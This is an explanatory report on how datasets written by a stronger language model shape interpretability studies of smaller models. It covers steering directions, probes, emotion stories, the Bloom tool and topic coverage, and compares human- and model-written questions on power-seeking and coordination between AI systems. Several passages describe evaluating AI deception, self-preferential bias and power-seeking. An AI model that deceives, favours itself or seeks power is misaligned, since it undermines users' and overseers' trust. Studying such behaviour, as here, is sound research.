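# Prompt datasets written by a stronger model, and how they bias interpretability studies of smaller models

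## What are model-generated prompt datasets, and why do interpretability studies use them?

A model-generated prompt dataset is a collection of texts written by a language model so that researchers can study how a model, usually a different one, processes them. The texts may be instructions, questions, short stories or whole conversations. Such datasets are now common in interpretability research, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines as going beyond a model's outputs to study what the model has learned and what causes its behaviour. The writing model is often the more capable of the two, because small open models are cheap to run and have accessible internals, while large commercial models are good at writing text to a specification.

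In *Neural Transparency*, for example, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) wanted to show people who design their own chatbots what personality a given system prompt would produce (a system prompt is the standing instruction that configures a chatbot before any user writes to it). They chose eight traits, including empathy, sycophancy and toxicity. For each trait, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair calling for the trait and the other for its opposite. One empathy pair contrasts compassion and active listening with detachment and a focus on facts. Haiku also wrote 40 situation questions, such as how to support a close friend who has just lost a job.

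The researchers ran every combination of system prompt and question through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, producing 400 responses. GPT-4.1-mini, from OpenAI, then rated each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expressed the trait. The researchers kept a response to a trait-eliciting prompt if it scored above 50, and a response to an opposite prompt if it scored below 50.

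Haiku was the generator, the model that writes a dataset's material. Llama was the studied model, whose internal workings the researchers examined. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge model, which scores or labels text.

### From texts to a direction

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of processing stages called layers. At each layer it computes a long vector of numbers for every token. This vector is the activation. Karny and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens of a response, so that each response became a single vector per layer, and then compared the two groups of responses. Let $P$ be the set of responses that show the trait, $N$ the set that show its opposite, and $h_\ell(x)$ the averaged activation of response $x$ at layer $\ell$. The difference-of-means direction is

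$$d_\ell = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h_\ell(x).$$

The subtraction should cancel whatever the two groups have in common, leaving the trait. Researchers therefore use contrastive pairs, which are two texts that should differ only in the property under study. *Persona Non Grata* (2026), which covers the Big Five personality traits, uses 200 sentence pairs per trait and matches the sentences in each pair for length, topic and syntax. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which studies altruism and other strategic traits in the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5-7B, subtracts within each pair and then averages the differences. This gives the same vector as averaging each group first, as long as both groups contain the same pairs. However, the filter is stricter, because a response on the wrong side of the judge's cut-off removes its partner too.

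Matching matters because of confounders, features of the text such as style, length or topic that vary together with the label. Karny and colleagues came across a feature that could easily become one. Shorter system prompts produced scores of larger magnitude than longer ones with equivalent content, and the scores were stable only when prompts consisted of complete, properly punctuated sentences. Neither length nor punctuation has anything to do with empathy. If a generator happened to write its warm prompts short and its cold prompts long, some of the measured difference in warmth would be a difference in length. (How such a feature gets into the direction is the subject of a later section.)

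Once researchers have a direction, they can use it to read the model or to change it. Reading means projecting an activation $a$ onto the direction,

$$s = \frac{a \cdot d_\ell}{\lVert d_\ell \rVert},$$

which gives a single number for how far the activation points towards the trait. Changing the model means steering: *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a method that steers models from one word meaning to another, adds a vector to the model's hidden state as it generates text, which biases the output away from one continuation and towards another.

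Karny and colleagues needed their directions only to measure traits. To pick the best layer and check their scores, they had Haiku write 25 more system prompts per trait, five at each of five levels of intensity, and tested how well the score tracked the level. At layer 20, the level accounted for 73 to 90 percent of the variance in the scores for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, a little over half for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34 percent for hallucination. The fits are respectable for most traits, but Haiku wrote both the prompts used to find the directions and the prompts used to test them, so the fits are weaker evidence of how well the scores work on system prompts that people write.

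In the user study that followed, 80 participants wrote the prompts themselves, designing a chatbot for emotional support and predicting its traits. Their predictions differed significantly from the computed scores on eleven of the fifteen trait expressions that the researchers could analyse. The researchers attribute the gap to participants' error, which may be partly right. But they had set the two ends of the scoring scale with prompts in which Haiku expressed each trait, or its opposite, as strongly as possible, so a participant who "overestimated" empathy was judged on a scale whose top was an extreme example of Haiku's writing.

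Moving from Haiku's prompts to the participants' prompts is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the texts researchers fit a method on and the texts they apply it to. Distribution shift is easiest to measure with a probe, the other main tool in this literature. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations. According to the survey by Barez and colleagues, probing was most productive from 2016 to 2019, when researchers tested whether properties such as syntactic category or sentence length could be recovered from a layer. More recently, researchers have used probes to monitor models in use.

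Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes to recognise whether a chatbot's reply had followed the user's instruction. Probes trained on 590 conversations, generated from only a definition and one example, averaged 0.71 on the evaluation data. The same type of probe reached 0.98 when trained on data from the same distribution as the evaluation data. The activations therefore evidently contained the information, and most of the shortfall came from the generated text.

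### Why researchers have a model write the text

For many behaviours, most clearly deception, there is little natural text to collect. Testing a deception detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the field does not yet have them. Most chatbots have a helpful, honest default persona that has historically been hard to push into deceiving anyone, so researchers commonly place the model in a fictional scenario that encourages lying.

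Researchers can get many examples of a behaviour by staging it in prompts, but it may be unclear what those examples show. A model that lies in a spy story may be deceiving someone or just playing an assigned part. Smith and colleagues showed several Google models the scenarios from MASK, an honesty benchmark. All but one of the models rated most groups of scenarios as much less plausible than system prompts from real users.

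Model-generated datasets also address a shortage of labelled data. Checkervarty reports that the training data for monitoring probes is "almost always synthetic", because labelled conversations are scarcest for the concepts that people most want to monitor. A generator can write text to fit a label chosen in advance. In Checkervarty's study, each request contained a one-line task, a paragraph defining the class, one hand-written contrastive example and an instruction to produce a batch of new and diverse conversations. Requests continued until each class had 300 conversations. This avoided the need to search logs for rare events or pay annotators to recognise them.

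A written specification should also give researchers control over content, which is perhaps its most attractive feature for interpretability work. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write twelve stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, or 205,200 in all. No collection of published fiction would supply twelve stories about each of 171 emotions on the same topic. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal testimony, gave the generator the name of an emotion but barred it from using that word or a direct synonym in the story, so the emotion had to come through in behaviour and context.

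The generator may not follow the specification, and checking its output is much slower than generating it. Hollowell read 300 of the 205,200 stories and judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion. That rate is reassuring, although it rests on one reader and about 0.15 percent of the corpus. The check was also limited to whether the emotion was present, so it doesn't show what else the generator included with it.

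### Who writes the text, and who labels it

Model-generated datasets differ in how much of the text comes from the generator, and the difference determines what can go wrong.

In some studies the generator writes only the prompts and the studied model answers them. In *Neural Transparency*, for example, the researchers took activations from Llama's own responses, so the wording they measured was Llama's. Researchers call such text on-policy; this report calls it own-response text. The generator still influences the results, because a model's activations on its response also depend on the prompt, and Haiku's output determined the situations and what an empathetic instruction looks like. The judge also affected which responses counted. The researchers suspect that refusals left fewer examples for safety-relevant traits, and they suggest this as one reason those directions may be less faithful.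 Prompts that work on one model may also work differently on another. Smith and colleagues warn that a test environment built for one model needs manual checks before anyone uses it on a second.

In other studies, the generator writes everything and the studied model only reads it. Hollowell, for example, studied the base version of Gemma 2 27B, a Google model trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. For each emotion, Hollowell averaged Gemma's activations over the relevant stories, from the 50th token onward, and subtracted the average over all 171 emotions. *Reading Between The Lines* uses nearly the same method on a smaller scale, with 2,875 stories by Claude Opus 4.5 and activations from layer 21 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These designs give researchers full control over the input. However, they show how the studied model represents text written by another model, which may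 differ from what happens inside it when it writes its own.

The generator, or a separate judge, can also supply the labels. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes to flag conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. GPT-4o wrote the training examples and rated each from 1 to 10, both for how high the stakes were and for how confident it was in that rating. The researchers discarded examples with middling stakes or low confidence. They also used GPT-4o to label their evaluation data, most of it natural text, in the same way. The best probe averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on the development portion of that data.

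This figure measures agreement with GPT-4o on cases that GPT-4o found clear. The researchers annotated subsets by hand and found high consistency with the automatic labels, so the labels are unlikely to be wrong. This check doesn't show how the probe handles the borderline cases that the filter removed. The studied model, Llama-3.3-70B, is itself large, so this is not an example of a strong model writing for a much weaker one, but the study would depend on a single model for text and labels either way.

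McKenzie and colleagues also show that using a model to write prompts doesn't always give researchers the control they expect. When they asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, the results relied too heavily on particular words. They had to split the task into steps, and they used a classifier based only on which words occur to remove examples that were easy to label from words such as "minor" or "trivial". A probe trained on the early drafts could have scored well by detecting vocabulary.

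### What the text carries with it

An experiment on generated text shows how the studied model processes that text, and generated text has recognisable patterns. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected answers to the same prompts from five chat models of 2024, including ChatGPT and Claude, and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each answer. It was right 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. Shuffling the words of each text barely reduced accuracy, so much of the signal lies in word choice. But accuracy also stayed above 90 percent after another model rephrased or translated the texts, and well above chance after it summarised them. Paraphrasing a dataset is therefore unlikely to remove the patterns that identify its generator.

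A generator's style becomes a confounder when it differs between the two sides of a contrast for reasons unrelated to the concept. If Claude writes its joyful and sad stories with the same mannerisms, those mannerisms largely cancel in the difference of means. Even habits that cancel limit how far a result generalises, so Hollowell restricts every geometric claim in the study to emotion "as Claude renders it in fiction", as opposed to emotion in naturally occurring text.

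Accepting that restriction is reasonable because Hollowell was replicating a study by Sofroniew and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the generator and the studied model. Keeping the same generator and changing only the studied model makes the two models comparable. If Gemma had written its own stories, nobody could have told whether a difference between the results came from what the models wrote or from how they represent it.

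The drawback is that a study with a single fixed generator cannot show how that generator affected the results. Hollowell lists a second corpus, written by another model or by people, among the experiments still to run, and regards the outcome as open. Some evidence suggests that the choice of generator matters little for certain purposes. *PERSONA* (2026), a study of personality control, used several models, including small open ones, to write the contrasting prompts, and the resulting directions all steered LLaMA-3-8B effectively. However, effective steering is a fairly weak test, since two directions can shift a model's personality the same way and still differ in what else they contain.

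## How does a stronger model turn an idea into a dataset?

A researcher who wants to study carelessness or grief in a language model usually starts with a word and a short definition. The finished dataset may contain thousands of texts, few of whose details the researcher chose. Four recipes published between 2022 and 2026 show how the generator, the judge and the studied model determine the rest. The generator isn't always the stronger model, and in one recipe the same model wrote and read the texts.

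### Statements to agree or disagree with

In 2022, Perez and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which introduced 154 datasets on subjects such as personality, political views and sycophancy. Until then, researchers had mostly paid people to write test questions, which was slow and expensive, or used existing data, which was not always available.

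In the simplest version of the method, the researchers described a behaviour or a type of person. The generator wrote statements that a person fitting the description would agree with, and others that the person would reject. A second model scored how well each statement fitted its intended label, and the researchers kept the statements with the most confident scores. Crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, then rated the examples as highly relevant and agreed with 90 to 100 percent of the labels. The researchers used the studied model only at the end, when they asked it whether it would make each statement itself.

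The crowdworkers' agreement is good evidence that the individual labels were right, but weaker evidence that each dataset is good as a whole. Someone who rates questions one at a time is unlikely to notice that forty of them are near-copies, or that an important part of the behaviour is missing. The next section covers flaws that later readers found in some of these datasets. A generator that has misunderstood a concept will also write poor questions about it, and a filtering model with similar training may well fail to remove them.

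Perez and colleagues used Anthropic's models both to generate the data and as the models they studied, so the generator was not much stronger than the models being tested. They measured only the models' answers. Later researchers adapted the approach to study activations, which meant generating text in two contrasting versions.

### Instructions that switch a trait on and off

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that produces such contrasts automatically. *PERSONA* applies that pipeline to ten traits, the two ends of each Big Five personality dimension.

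The researchers choose the traits to study and describe them, but a short description leaves room for interpretation. *PERSONA* defines "careless" as "Spontaneous, flexible, and less concerned with details", which sounds more easy-going than careless. A generator will write instructions for sloppy work if it follows the name, or for improvisation if it follows the definition. The resulting directions could differ considerably despite having the same label.

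The generator, here Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then writes five contrasting pairs of system prompts and forty questions, the same numbers as in the study by Karny and colleagues. Half of the questions are for extracting the direction and half are for validating it. The generator also writes the rubric that the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, uses to score the responses from 0 to 100.

The studied model answers twenty extraction questions under each of ten prompts that either elicit or suppress the trait, which gives 200 combinations. Chen and colleagues discard responses that do not match their prompt, using the same cut-off of 50 as Karny and colleagues, and take the difference of means between the two groups of remaining responses.

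Once the researchers have a direction, they use it to steer the studied model on the other twenty questions, the validation set, and check whether the judge's scores go up. *PERSONA* also uses this test to choose the layer. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering at layer 20 gave an average trait score of 71.4, compared with 50.5 to 56.9 at the four other layers tested. So Claude's questions and rubric helped determine which layer the researchers studied. Splitting the questions in half guards against a direction that works only on particular questions, but Claude wrote both halves.

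The judge's scoring, at least, seems sound. Three human experts rated 200 responses, and their average ratings correlated with GPT-4.1-mini's at 0.91. GPT-4o wrote the questions for this check by turning items from the BFI-44, an established personality questionnaire, into everyday scenarios. The check is therefore more independent of Claude, but the experts were not assessing the questions that produced the directions.

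Results for one trait suggest that the choice of test questions may matter. When the researchers steered Qwen towards self-interest at layer 20, it scored only 10.7 out of 100 on Claude's questions. They attribute such low scores to safety training, which makes the model resist antisocial traits. Yet on PersonalityBench, an outside benchmark, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct scored 4.75 out of 5 when steered towards the same end of the dimension, and a simple prompt did just as well. The two tests used different models, questions and judges, so the cause of the gap is unclear. It may be safety training, or a difference in what counts as self-interest in the two sets of questions.

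The relations between traits are ambiguous in a similar way. The directions for "calm" and "dependable" have a cosine similarity of 0.75, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. *PERSONA* attributes this to cultural stereotypes that the studied model absorbed from its training text. That is plausible, but Claude wrote the instructions for both traits. If it tended to describe calm people as steady and reliable, the studied model would have produced overlapping responses just by following the instructions.

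### Stories that show an emotion without naming it

In the persona-vector method, the model being studied writes the responses. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew et al., 2026) instead uses complete stories written by the generator. Hollowell repeated the extraction on Gemma and reprints the original prompts and lists.

The researchers chose the 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and the 100 topics, which range from the mundane ("A neighbor wants to install a fence") to the more loaded ("A chef receives a harsh review from a food critic"). Every emotion is paired with every topic, so Claude has to write about a jubilant tenant who has just received an eviction notice as well as a worried one. This design is sensible because if Claude had chosen its own topics, the grief stories would probably have been full of funerals, and a direction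 for grief would have been partly a direction for funerals. However, some stories need a contrived plot to make the emotion fit.

The prompt is a template with blanks for the number of stories, the topic and the emotion. Each story must include "a character who is feeling" the emotion, but can't use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, a ban that *Reading Between The Lines* later adopted. The permitted ways of conveying the feeling are behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. The template asks for a mix of first-person and third-person narration and includes the line "Try to make them diverse and not use the same turns of phrase". Claude decided everything else, including the characters, the plot and the gestures that show an emotion such as resentment.

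The ban on naming the emotion keeps the direction from merely detecting the word "sad". None of the 300 stories Hollowell read used its own emotion word or an obvious variant. That check did not cover synonyms, though, and the permitted ways of showing emotion have their own stock vocabulary, such as clenched jaws for anger. One of the two failed stories was meant to show perplexity but showed guilt instead. Since no judge model filters the stories in this recipe, such mistakes enter the averages, but they seem too rare to do much harm.

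After averaging the activations and subtracting the overall mean, the researchers clean the directions. Sofroniew and colleagues had found that features unrelated to emotion could influence activation along the raw directions. They therefore had Claude write emotionally neutral dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, on the same topics. The instructions for these are strict: "NO emotional content whatsoever", and not even a "Great question!" from the assistant. The researchers ran the dialogues through the studied model and found the principal components of its activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. They took enough components to cover half of the variance and removed them from each emotion direction. If the columns of $U$ are these components and $\tilde{v}_e$ is the raw direction for emotion $e$, the cleaned direction is

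$$v_e = (I - UU^\top)\,\tilde{v}_e.$$

The formula subtracts $UU^\top \tilde{v}_e$, the part of the emotion direction that lies along the neutral components. On Gemma, with 500 neutral dialogues, this step removed 18 percent of the variance in the raw directions.

The step can only remove kinds of variation that occur in the neutral text. Requests for code or geography facts vary in many ways, but they have no narrator, scenery or body language. If Claude tends to set its melancholy stories on rainy evenings, a set of assistant dialogues is little help in finding and removing the effect of the rain.

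### The same protocol with other models

In the original study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 both wrote the stories and read them, but later researchers used other models for one or both roles. Van der Ben and colleagues (2026), whom Hollowell discusses, had each of two small models write its own stories, so the writer was no stronger than the model being studied.

| Study | Generator | Studied model | Emotion stories | Neutral text |
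|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 205,200 (171 emotions, 100 topics, 12 per pair) | Assistant dialogues |
| Hollowell | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B, base version | 205,200 (same design) | 500 assistant dialogues |
| *Reading Between The Lines* | Claude Opus 4.5 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2,875 (23 emotions, 25 topics, 5 per pair) | 250 stories |
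| Van der Ben and colleagues | Each studied model | Apertus-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B | 1,539 per model (171 emotions, 9 each) | 40 stories |

*Reading Between The Lines* is an example of a strong model writing for a much smaller one. The researchers had built WitnessSim, a simulator on which lawyers can practise taking depositions (questioning witnesses under oath before a trial). They wanted to know whether emotions followed a similar course in simulated and real depositions, and they measured this using the activations of Llama, which wrote neither the stories nor the testimony.

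The researchers kept the wording of Anthropic's story prompt but chose their own emotions and topics. One topic was "A gardener finds a neighbor has been harvesting their vegetable garden". They read a layer about two-thirds of the way through Llama's 32 layers, as in the original study. For the cleaning step, they used neutral stories instead of assistant dialogues. This is arguably an improvement, because neutral stories share the features of fiction that the cleaning should remove.

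They then tested the directions on 40 held-out stories per emotion, ranking the 23 emotions by score for each story. The correct emotion ranked 3.9th on average, compared with 12th by chance, so Llama's activations do distinguish the emotions that Claude was told to portray, though imperfectly. The researchers conclude only that the directions separate the concepts used to build them, not that they measure human emotion.

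Applying the directions to testimony is a much bigger step. The researchers scored every turn of 55 real transcripts from ten witnesses and of simulated depositions of the same witnesses, then compressed each deposition to 20 points in time. The average correlation between real and simulated emotional trajectories was small, at 0.148, but it exceeded all 1,000 values they got by shuffling the time points.

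The simulated witnesses' scores also varied much less. In one example, the real witness's scores ran from about 0.05 to 0.30 and the simulated witness's from about 0 to 0.08. The researchers conclude that the simulator produces flatter emotional behaviour than real people do. They may be right, but the directions come from fiction that Claude wrote, and transcripts of human speech differ from model-written testimony in many ways besides emotion.

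Studies can keep a setting from an earlier protocol even when the original reason for it no longer applies. Hollowell, following Sofroniew and colleagues, averages activations from the 50th token onward because a story has usually established its emotion by then. *Reading Between The Lines* applies the same rule to stories and witnesses' answers, with the different aim of reducing the influence of formatting at the start of the text. The rule suits a story of several paragraphs, but a witness may well finish answering before the 50th token.

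### Whole conversations from one description

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), an open-source tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, gives even more of the work to the generator. It turns a description of a behaviour into a set of test conversations and scores them. Bloom measures what models do and does not examine their activations, but interpretability researchers can run its conversations through the model they are studying.

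The researcher writes a configuration file, called a seed, which contains the description, any example conversations, and settings such as the number of turns. One description covers self-preferential bias, "the tendency of models to knowingly choose options that favor themselves" when they should be neutral judges. Bloom then works in four stages:

1. In the understanding stage, a model reads the seed and writes a fuller account of the behaviour and how it might arise. Later stages reuse this account.
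2. In the ideation stage, a model invents scenarios, including the situation, the user's character and the studied model's system prompt.
3. In the rollout stage, a model plays the user, and any software tools in the scenario, while the studied model responds.
4. In the judgment stage, a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and another model summarises the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or higher. The researcher can also set how varied the scenarios are. At a diversity of 0.2, a set of 50 conversations contains ten distinct scenarios and four variations on each, so a dataset can have far fewer independent situations than conversations.

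For their published benchmarks, Gupta and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.1 in all four stages and tested 16 models on four behaviours. Claude Opus 4.1 was not stronger than every model tested, since the 16 included the newer Claude Opus 4.5. In a separate study of self-preferential bias, Opus 4.1 was itself one of the models tested.

To validate Bloom, the researchers used system prompts to give models ten unusual traits, such as flattery or growing steadily more peppy, and compared them with unprompted versions. Bloom told the two versions apart for every trait except self-promotion, which the unprompted model already showed at a similar rate. This is a useful check that the pipeline can detect a behaviour when it is there, but a fairly easy one, because the researchers used the same description to instruct the model and to seed the test. A trait that arose in training might not match anyone's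 description so closely.

The judge, Claude Opus 4.1, also agreed well with human labels, with a rank correlation of 0.86 on 40 hand-labelled conversations. The researchers note that its advantage over other judges is probably due in part to the judge's instructions, which they refined using mistakes made by Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The model that plays the user can strongly affect how much of a behaviour appears. When the researchers kept the scenarios fixed and changed only this model, the prompted and unprompted versions differed in increasing pep by about one point on the ten-point scale with GPT-5 as the user, compared with about six points with other models. A low elicitation rate can therefore mean that the studied model rarely shows the behaviour, or that the model playing the user did little to elicit it. Successful conversations will also tend to be shorter, because a rollout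 ends when the behaviour appears or the turns run out. A researcher who compared activations between successful and unsuccessful conversations would have to correct for length.

Example conversations probably give the researcher the most control. In the study of self-preferential bias, Opus 4.1 without examples drifted towards a different kind of scenario, which was valid but less closely tied to the behaviour. A single example raised the measured rates, and further similar examples added little. Changing how much the generator and judge reasoned altered the ranking of the studied models considerably, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased in nearly every configuration.

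Bloom's flexibility makes it a poor source of contrastive pairs. Gupta and colleagues warn that it cannot guarantee a change of exactly one word between two test cases, and a difference of means depends on that kind of control. For single-turn tests, a researcher can make Bloom use fixed prompts so that every studied model receives the same text, but would still have to match the two sides of a contrast separately.

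## How does the generator's choice of topics shape which behaviours are studied?

"Power-seeking" could describe a chatbot that accepts a seat on a committee, or a software agent that keeps more access to a server than its task requires. If a researcher asks a generator for 500 examples of power-seeking, it will produce some mixture of such cases, and that mixture then serves as the study's definition of the term. The generator proposes topics and may refuse or soften some of them. A script then removes duplicates, and a judge discards examples that score badly. Each step can change the mixture without anyone intending it.

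For a difference-of-means direction, the effect is easy to write down. Suppose both sides of the contrast cover the same topics in the same proportions. Let $w_t$ be the share of examples about topic $t$, and $d_t$ the difference of means computed from that topic alone. Then

$$d = \sum_t w_t\, d_t, \qquad \sum_t w_t = 1.$$

The direction is a weighted average over topics, with weights determined by the dataset. If the studied model represents every kind of power-seeking in the same way, the $d_t$ are all alike and the weights don't matter. Otherwise, topics that the generator rarely writes about contribute little to the direction, and topics it never writes about contribute nothing.

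### What the generator proposes

In some pipelines, a model writes the whole list of topics. *STELLAR-E* (2026), a system for building tests of language-model applications, prompts a model for topics of at most three words for each type of question. A judge then checks that each topic makes sense and relates to the question type, which can remove bad topics but can't add ones the model missed.

Gaps in topic coverage are likely because models tend to repeat the same ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended queries 50 times each. They compared the responses using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's content. In 79 percent of cases, one model's responses to a single query had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses to the same query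 ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. A second generator may therefore add less new material than a researcher expects.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same question share a subject, a language and usually a format, so they will look similar whatever ideas they contain. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used responses from the original study to measure how similar answers are when they express different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of such pairs exceeded 0.8. The same-prompt pairs that Jiang and colleagues reported exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

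Neither study shows that models are narrower than people, because neither has a comparable set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from crowdworkers in a small pilot, but suspected that models had written most of the submissions.

They also counted ideas directly. Fifteen recent models wrote 750 metaphors about time, and another model labelled what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of them. One way to summarise such a distribution is the effective number of ideas,

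$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of idea $i$. Three equally common ideas give a value of 3. Among the 617 responses that committed to a single metaphor, eleven different comparisons appeared, but the effective number was only 1.86. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve subjects tested, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity, so this is an extreme case. It does show how hundreds of examples can contain little more than one idea.

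Asking a model for originality increases the variety of its ideas less than it seems to. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective rank of the embeddings, a measure of how many dimensions they spread over, rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. The most common idea became less dominant, but this change is hard to interpret because the labelling model also failed to classify about twice as many responses. The emotion-story template's instruction to make the stories diverse may similarly vary the phrasing more than the situations.

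Another popular remedy is to have the generator write from the perspective of many different people. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, found that two sets of prompts made this way were more repetitive than two human-written sets on all five of their measures. Personas did make larger models' responses more varied, but a detailed description, such as a PR manager with a list of specialities, worked no better than just "a PR manager". Most of these measures concern wording, so they are only indirect evidence about topics.

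### What drops out along the way

When the generator refuses to write about a topic, the finished dataset doesn't record the refusal, which makes refusals difficult to study. Softened examples, such as a blackmail scene that turns into a firm conversation, are also hard to spot because the dataset doesn't record the change.

The closest evidence concerns difficulty. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three commercial models write texts for testing machine translation. The models translated their own texts better when they had written a reference translation along with each text. For Gemini 2.5 Pro translating from Bemba, a language of southern Africa, the error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73, but the other two models improved much less. The researchers conclude that models avoid text that they can't translate well. A generator with safety training might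 similarly avoid scenes that it has learned not to write, but these experiments don't test that.

Such avoidance matters most when the model that writes the dataset is also the one being studied, as in the original emotion study, because the texts may then favour situations that the model handles easily. *Silencer* (2025) describes a related self-bias in benchmarks, where a model does relatively better on questions it generated than on human-annotated ones. When the generator is stronger than the studied model, it may instead write situations that the smaller model cannot follow.

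Removing duplicates could also remove different ideas, depending on the rule for what counts as a duplicate. One option is to discard any text whose embedding is too close to that of a text already in the dataset. Results from Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that, with a cut-off of 0.8, this rule would treat between a fifth and a third of pairs with different ideas as duplicates. It could discard a metaphor of time as a thief because the dataset already contained one of time as a river.

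Models used to judge prompts have their own preferences. *CHIMERA* (2026) used o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare mathematics and physics problems written by two models with problems from HLE, a human-written benchmark. Both judges gave the model-written problems higher average scores. *CHIMERA* takes this as a sign that the generated problems are of comparable quality. That may be right, but each judge comes from the same company as one of the generators, and the judges may just prefer the way models write. Either way, filtering a mixed dataset by such scores would remove a larger share of the human-written text than of the model-written text.

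Judges may also be least reliable on unusual examples. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each item and found that model judges matched those ratings less well where people's preferences differed, even when the responses were of similar overall quality. A strict cut-off could therefore discard examples that some readers would consider the best in the set.

### Human and model questions about the same behaviour

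A comparison from 2024 shows the combined effect of these choices. The researchers used the part of Perez and colleagues' 2022 collection that covers risks from advanced AI. Its roughly 24,500 multiple-choice questions fall into 16 categories, including desire for power, desire for wealth and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. People wrote about a third of the questions and models wrote the rest. If both sets measured the same behaviours equally well, a model should answer both sets similarly.

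The rate of answers matching the behaviour differed between the human-written and model-written questions by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 points for Claude 3 Haiku. In the most extreme case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25 percent of the human-written questions and 88 percent of the model-written ones. The researchers repeated the test four times and found statistically significant differences in 14 of the 16 categories, although they give the number as 15 in their appendix.

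The power-seeking result may be wrong, because the model-written questions on power-seeking and wealth-seeking had inverted answer keys, which marked the wrong option as the match. The researchers report this error but don't say whether they corrected it before making the comparison. If they did not, Haiku's true rate on the model-written questions was about 12 percent, and the gap was 13 points in the other direction. The averages over all 16 categories are more reliable, since the researchers report this error in only two categories.

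The questions themselves also differed enough that a simple classifier using sentence embeddings could separate the human-written power-seeking questions from the model-written ones with 99 percent accuracy, even though the researchers found random samples hard to tell apart by eye. They asked a language model to describe the differences, and its answer included formality, readability, real-world context and subjects such as politics and the media. Topic probably explains only part of the classifier's accuracy, because the embeddings included the answer options, and some human-written questions had as many as eight options while the model-written ones always had two.

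The researchers then regenerated the questions with a newer model, using the original definitions and examples. The response gap fell to 2 or 3 points, but only when they also gave the model topics from the human-written set. They found these topics with non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that reduces the thousands of words in a collection to a few groups of words that tend to occur together. For power-seeking, they turned these groups into instructions to write about supervision, the appeal of power, personal desires, the evaluation of ideas, and the US presidency. The classifier's accuracy fell to 70 percent.

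A shared definition, shared examples and a better generator were not enough to reproduce the human results. The power-seeking results depended partly on the situations in which the questions offered power. The size of that effect is unknown because the researchers do not report the gap for the new questions without the added topics. The newer generator probably closed some of the gap by making fewer mistakes.

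#### Why the human questions are not the standard

The researchers left the human topics out of their final datasets. They argue that people can also be careless or biased, and that the human-written questions do not cover every topic of interest. A dataset that matched those questions would have the same gaps.

GPT-4o-mini, the judge, also rated the human-written questions lower, at an average of 7.2 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the model-written ones. The researchers chose a judge from a different model family than the generator because models tend to rate their own text higher. This is a sensible precaution, but the judge could still rate model-written text higher in general, and the *CHIMERA* results don't rule this out.

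The scoring rules also help define power-seeking. A question that asks a model what it prefers can score at most 7, while one that reveals the preference through a choice of action can score higher. The researchers discarded questions that scored below 7, so direct questions could be kept. A cut-off of 8 would have excluded them, limiting power-seeking to what models choose rather than what they report about themselves.

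#### Limit testing and measures of diversity

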